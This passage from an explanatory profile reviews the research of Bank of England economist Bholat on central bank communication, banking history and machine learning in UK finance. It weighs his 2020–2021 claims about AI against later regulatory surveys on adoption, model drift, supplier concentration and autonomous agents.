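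They then compared a relatable text with a Visual Summary shortened to the same length, 425 words. The relatable text scored 19 percent higher on understanding (2.67 against 2.25) and about 6 percent higher on trust (6.73 against 6.32 out of 10). The gap in understanding looks large partly because shortening the Visual Summary had lowered its score. Compared with the 879-word plain text with visuals, the relatable text raised understanding by only about 7 percent, but its advantage in trust was almost as large as before, so trust is the stronger argument for relatable writing.

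The experiments don't show which part of relatability matters. The interactive chart probably contributed little, since only 9.9 percent of the Relatable Summary's readers in the first experiment used it. The researchers also paid people to take part, whereas most of the public hears about the Bank through newspapers, television and social media.

Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, cited the study by Bholat and colleagues in a 2019 speech in Sintra, Portugal. Haldane, Macaulay and McMahon were more cautious about simple messages in a later Bank paper, *The 3 E's of central bank communication with the public* (2020). They used an economic model to argue that reaching a wider audience helps when trust and engagement are low, but can leave people worse off unless the central bank also explains, engages and educates.

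### Culture, the crisis of 1847 and bad loans

Much of Bholat's other research at the Bank concerned how financial institutions behave. His last working paper there, *Organisational culture and bank risk* (2021), written with Joel Suss, Alex Gillespie and Tom Reader, examined how a bank's internal culture relates to its riskiness. The subject is close to his earlier argument, made with Gray, that a bank's legal form can be a source of danger.

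Bholat also applied granular data to history. In a 2017 paper, he, Mike Anson, Miao Kang and Ryland Thomas used the Bank's daily transaction records to study its role as a lender of last resort, which lends in a panic when other lenders won't.

Kilian Rieder joined the four for a follow-up paper on how the Bank rationed credit during the crisis of 1847. The subtitle of the 2019 version, "frosted glass or raised eyebrows?", refers to two ways of lending. A lender behind frosted glass sees the security but not the borrower, while one that raises an eyebrow also judges the borrower.

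Three papers from 2016 dealt with more technical subjects. Bholat and Robin Darbyshire wrote about how central banks keep their own accounts, and later turned the work into a book chapter. Bholat and Ulrich Atz studied peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match lenders with borrowers. With Rosa Lastra, Sheri Markose, Andrea Miglionico and Kallol Sen, Bholat compared how regulators and accountants treat bad loans.

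The bad loans paper has 20 citations on EconPapers, compared with six for the 2017 study of supervisors' letters. The journal version of the bad loans paper was published in 2018, when a new accounting standard, IFRS 9, took effect. The standard requires lenders to record the losses they expect on loans, whereas the old rules generally made them wait for evidence that a loss had occurred.

### How much of his work was machine learning?

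EconPapers lists 16 works by Bholat from 2009 to 2021, counting versions of the same study once. Only two, the handbook and the study of supervisors' letters, are mainly about text mining or machine learning. Three more deal with how central banks collect and organise data. The other 11 cover banking history, accounting, communications and other economic subjects. He wrote five of the 16 alone, the last in 2016.

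The list somewhat understates his work on machine learning because it omits his writing on AI in banking and the 2019 article on the letters, which appeared in a humanities journal. It also includes no article in *The Economic Journal*, though it could be missing one published since its last update. His most cited article appeared in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*.

The subject labels on RePEc show a similar pattern. Its email service for new research has announced 12 of his papers, often under more than one subject. It labelled seven as macroeconomics, seven as monetary economics, four as economic history and only one, the 2017 letters study, as big data.

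## What has he reported and argued about AI in finance and the economy?

Bholat did most of his writing about AI as a subject, rather than as a research tool, between March 2020 and September 2021, late in his time at the Bank. It began with a conference on AI and the UK economy, which he helped to organise with Imperial College London and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. Because of the pandemic, the speakers recorded their talks instead of meeting in person. Bholat (2020) introduced the talks in an overview, *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy*, and said the views in it were his own and not necessarily the Bank's. Much of the overview summarises the work of the more than twenty speakers, and only some of the arguments are his.

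### What he argued in March 2020

Bholat distinguished three meanings of AI, drawing on a book edited by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. The first is automation, including robots, which has been around for a long time. The second is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence, meaning machines that exceed human intelligence in general. Bholat called this "the stuff of sci-fi" and said it did not yet exist, though machines already beat people at certain tasks. The third, and in his view the most common, is machine learning, which is the subject of most of his remarks.

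Jon Danielsson of the LSE warned that if many firms adopt the same best-performing model and train it on similar data, a shock could lead them all to sell at once. Bholat reported this alongside a more hopeful finding by Joel Suss, a Bank researcher, that machine learning predicted distress at UK banks more accurately than standard models. Bholat did not say which effect would be larger.

Bholat himself concluded from the talks by Andy Haldane and Sheri Markose that people should be cautious about using models trained on past data to assess future financial stability. Machine learning had done best at tasks such as recognising faces and playing the board game Go, where the patterns or rules stay the same. Financial markets change, partly because people act on predictions about them. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. For example, if a model finds that banks with a certain pattern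 of funding tend to fail, and supervisors then press banks to change their funding, the link between that pattern and failure may disappear.

On fairness, Bholat started from research by Tarun Ramadorai of Imperial College, which suggested that machine learning could leave some borrowers worse off than older models did, notably among historically disadvantaged groups. Bholat inferred that it may be wise to write fairness into a model's objective. In a simple version, the model would minimise

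prediction error + λ × unfairness

When λ is zero, the model optimises only for accuracy. A larger λ makes treatment more equal but allows more error. Bholat thought it would be hard to make fairness measurable. He also cited the computer scientist Michael Kearns's point that even if a computer can plot the best available trade-offs, people have to choose among them.

He left AI's effect on the economy an open question. He contrasted a McKinsey forecast that AI would add about $13 trillion to global output by 2030 with a decade of weak productivity growth, and quoted a quip by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors that AI's effects were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He gave two possible reasons for this. First, the statistics might miss some of the value, because GDP mostly counts things with a market price, and programming languages such as R and Python are free. This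 was a theme of Jonathan Haskel, a speaker who sat on the Bank's interest-rate committee. Second, workers might not yet have learned to use the new tools well.

In finance, he added, heavy spending on AI could raise firms' costs in the short run, before it brought in any profit. He expected some occupations to disappear and new ones to appear. His example was cash machines. The number of bank tellers rose after they were introduced, and the machines turned tellers from cashiers into sales staff.

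His firmest prediction was that key decisions in bank supervision were unlikely to be automated, because supervisors can weigh a model's output against information that is hard to quantify. He was adding to the view of James Proudman, a senior adviser at the PRA, who had described a future of "cyborg supervision", in which people and machines work together. Bholat also wrote that machine learning needed people, "at least for now", to choose the algorithm, the target, the predictors and the measure of success. He cited his study of supervisors' letters as an example of how the Bank used machine learning.

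### What banks reported during Covid

Five months later, banks' experience of the pandemic was relevant to his warning about past data. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported a survey from August 2020. Bholat wrote it with Mohammed Gharbawi and Oliver Thew, who worked in the Bank's Fintech Hub. They received 32 voluntary replies and excluded the six from insurers because these were too few to represent that sector. The other 26 came from 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88 percent of UK bank assets.

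They published percentages. The numbers of banks in this table are the whole numbers out of 26 that fit them best.

| Effect of Covid | Share of banks | Number of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and data science more important | half | 13 |
| Machine learning and data science less important | 0% | 0 |
| Worse model performance | about 35% | 9 |
| More planned projects | about 35% | 9 |
| More resources for planned projects | 23% | 6 |
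| Fewer resources for planned projects | 11.5% | 3 |

The 11.5 percent that cut resources for planned projects is three of 26 banks, and a single bank moves any figure by almost four percentage points. If each of the nine banks that changed their resources had been equally likely to raise or cut them, six or more would have raised them about a quarter of the time. The 88 percent means the survey reached most of the industry by size, including every bank in the PRA's top category. But each reply counted equally, so the results do not show what share of the industry's assets belonged to banks that held a given view.

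Bholat and his co-authors concluded that investment and interest had held up, although they had expected banks to cut back, as businesses usually do in a downturn. The evidence is good for interest but weaker for investment, since most banks reported no change in resources for planned projects, and for existing projects about as many reported a cut as an increase (16 percent).

The banks received the questions through their PRA supervisors, so their replies show only what they were willing to tell their regulator in August 2020. The replies don't measure how much the banks spent or how well their models worked, and each bank judged for itself which changes were due to Covid. A bank might also have wanted to look modern and well run to its supervisor. Because it had little to gain from admitting that its models had got worse, the nine reports of worse model performance are more believable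 than the thirteen of greater importance.

### Data drift and concept drift

Bholat and his co-authors attributed the decline in performance to data drift, which they defined as a change in the underlying data, and concept drift, which they defined as a change in the data's statistical properties. These definitions overlap. Data scientists usually distinguish the two more sharply, using data drift to mean a change in the mix of cases and concept drift to mean that the same facts about a case come to predict a different outcome.

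A lender's model might estimate that 2 percent of borrowers with steady incomes default, compared with 10 percent of those whose incomes have fallen. If 5 percent of borrowers have had a fall in income, the model predicts an overall default rate of 2.4 percent (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10). If a recession then raises that share to 30 percent, a change known as data drift, the predicted rate rises to 4.4 percent (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10). The model may still be right about each borrower's risk, though it was trained on only a few borrowers whose incomes had fallen.

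Now suppose the government supports household incomes, and only 4 percent of the borrowers with lower incomes default, which is an example of concept drift. The true overall default rate is 2.6 percent, and the model overestimates the risk of every borrower in the group until the lender retrains it on newer data.

Two changes affected banks' models in 2020: unemployment was rising, and many lenders let customers postpone their mortgage payments, so a missed payment no longer meant what it had before. Traditional models needed recalibrating as well as machine learning ones, so the survey is not evidence that machine learning coped worse. Bholat and his co-authors also acknowledged that they did not know how important the affected models were to the banks.

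Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew also helped prepare a short summary, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021). It recommends more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests. This makes sense for either kind of drift, because a model can pass every test before launch and still fail when conditions change.

By April 2021 Bholat was more cautious about banks' investment in AI. In a follow-up for Bruegel, he, Gharbawi, Thew and Julia Anderson used the same survey but stressed the gap between banks' interest in AI and their spending on it. They added hiring data, which showed that banks recruited fewer AI specialists in 2020 than in earlier years. These data are useful because they don't depend on what banks told their supervisors. They suggested that lower profits and the poorer performance of existing models had made banks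 reluctant to pay for new projects.

They expected the pressure to cut costs to eventually lead banks to move money from new trading models to automating manual work such as mortgage assessments. They cited JP Morgan, which in 2016 had cut the review of commercial loan contracts from 360,000 hours of human work to a few seconds of computing.

### The Bank and FCA surveys

The Covid survey is separate from a larger survey that the Bank and the FCA ran jointly in 2019. The Bank's report on that survey, *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), has five named authors: Carsten Jung and Oliver Thew of the Bank, and Henrike Mueller, Simone Pedemonte and Simone Plances of the FCA. Bholat is not one of them, and they do not thank him in the acknowledgements. The two surveys are easy to confuse because Thew worked on both. In the Covid article, Bholat and his co-authors wrote that "we" had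 conducted the 2019 survey, but they were writing on behalf of the Bank.

The regulators approached 287 firms for the 2019 survey and received 106 replies. Two-thirds of the firms that replied were already using machine learning. Three more surveys have followed. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 58 percent of firms were using AI in 2022 and 75 percent in 2024. The newest survey came out on 26 October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 196 firms were using AI.

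The regulators caution against comparing the years directly, because the firms and the questions changed. The apparent fall in adoption between 2019 and 2022, for example, is much more likely to reflect a change in who replied than a real decline. Firms that use AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025, in which only 21 percent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones, so the 86 percent figure is a poor guide to the typical small financial firm.

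The 2026 survey also covered AI agents in detail, which can carry out tasks as well as make predictions. Of the 105 firms that answered the full set of questions, 80 percent had deployed agents. Most used them to support people's decisions, and 46 percent had agents that could take actions within fixed rules. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

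### The article with Susskind and his later commentary

Bholat wrote *The assessment* (Bholat and Susskind, 2021) with the economist Daniel Susskind, who spoke at the conference and wrote a book on the possibility of a world without work. The paper opens a special issue of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* based on papers from the conference. Bholat and Susskind review the growing use of AI in finance and what it means for consumers, competition, central banks and regulators, then discuss a more distant future in which AI is far more advanced.

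They conclude that AI will probably transform financial services, but that its impact remains complex and uncertain. That is a stronger claim than Bholat made in March 2020, when he asked whether talk of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" was fact or fiction and left the answer to the speakers. It is also hard to test, because the article's overall conclusion gives no date or size for the change.

Since leaving the Bank, Bholat has commented on AI mainly as a representative of Faculty, as in his 2024 piece on using text data. Faculty sells AI services, so it stands to gain if financial firms take such advice.

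### How his judgements have held up

Evidence since 2020 gives more support to optimists about AI's effect on productivity, but it is still limited. FStech's *UK financial institutions accelerate AI adoption as sector enters new phase of maturity* covers a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey of more than 100 senior leaders in finance. Nearly 60 percent said AI had improved productivity, up from 32 percent a year earlier. These are managers' own assessments, and the percentages don't show how large the gains were. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still described higher productivity as a potential benefit.

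Brynjolfsson, whose quip Bholat quoted, now believes that AI caused a productivity boom in 2025. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks it is too early to know. Bholat sensibly left the question open in 2020, and economists still disagree about it.

The follow-up for Bruegel was right about where banks and other financial firms would use AI. In the surveys, operations and IT accounted for about 22 percent of reported uses in 2024 and about 31 percent of reported systems in 2026, the largest share of any business area in both years. Bholat and his co-authors also expected the money to come from trading models, but the surveys don't show whether it did.

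Danielsson's concern about shared models has become more pressing. Bholat and his co-authors had similarly warned in the Covid article that banks using the same supplier and model might behave alike. Outside suppliers provided 17 percent of AI uses in 2022, 33 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2026. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all model suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022.

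A common supplier poses the danger Danielsson described only if its models drive decisions to buy and sell. In the 2026 survey, no more than 9 percent of firms used agents, or expected to in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. But that figure covers only agents, and some firms were already using other kinds of machine learning to execute trades in 2019.

In 2021 the Bank recommended continuous monitoring as the remedy for drift, but only about half of the firms that answered the full 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems.

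The surveys cover financial firms, not the PRA, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether people keep making key supervisory decisions. Firms have so far been cautious about handing decisions to AI. In 2024, 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2 percent figure for 2026 is a share of firms, not of uses, so the two figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same.

Bholat's description of how people build models is more out of date. In 2020 he expected people to make the main technical choices, at least for the time being. Coding agents, now among the most common kinds of agent in UK finance, can write and test a model. A person may still decide what the model should predict, but no longer has to do all the technical work of building it.
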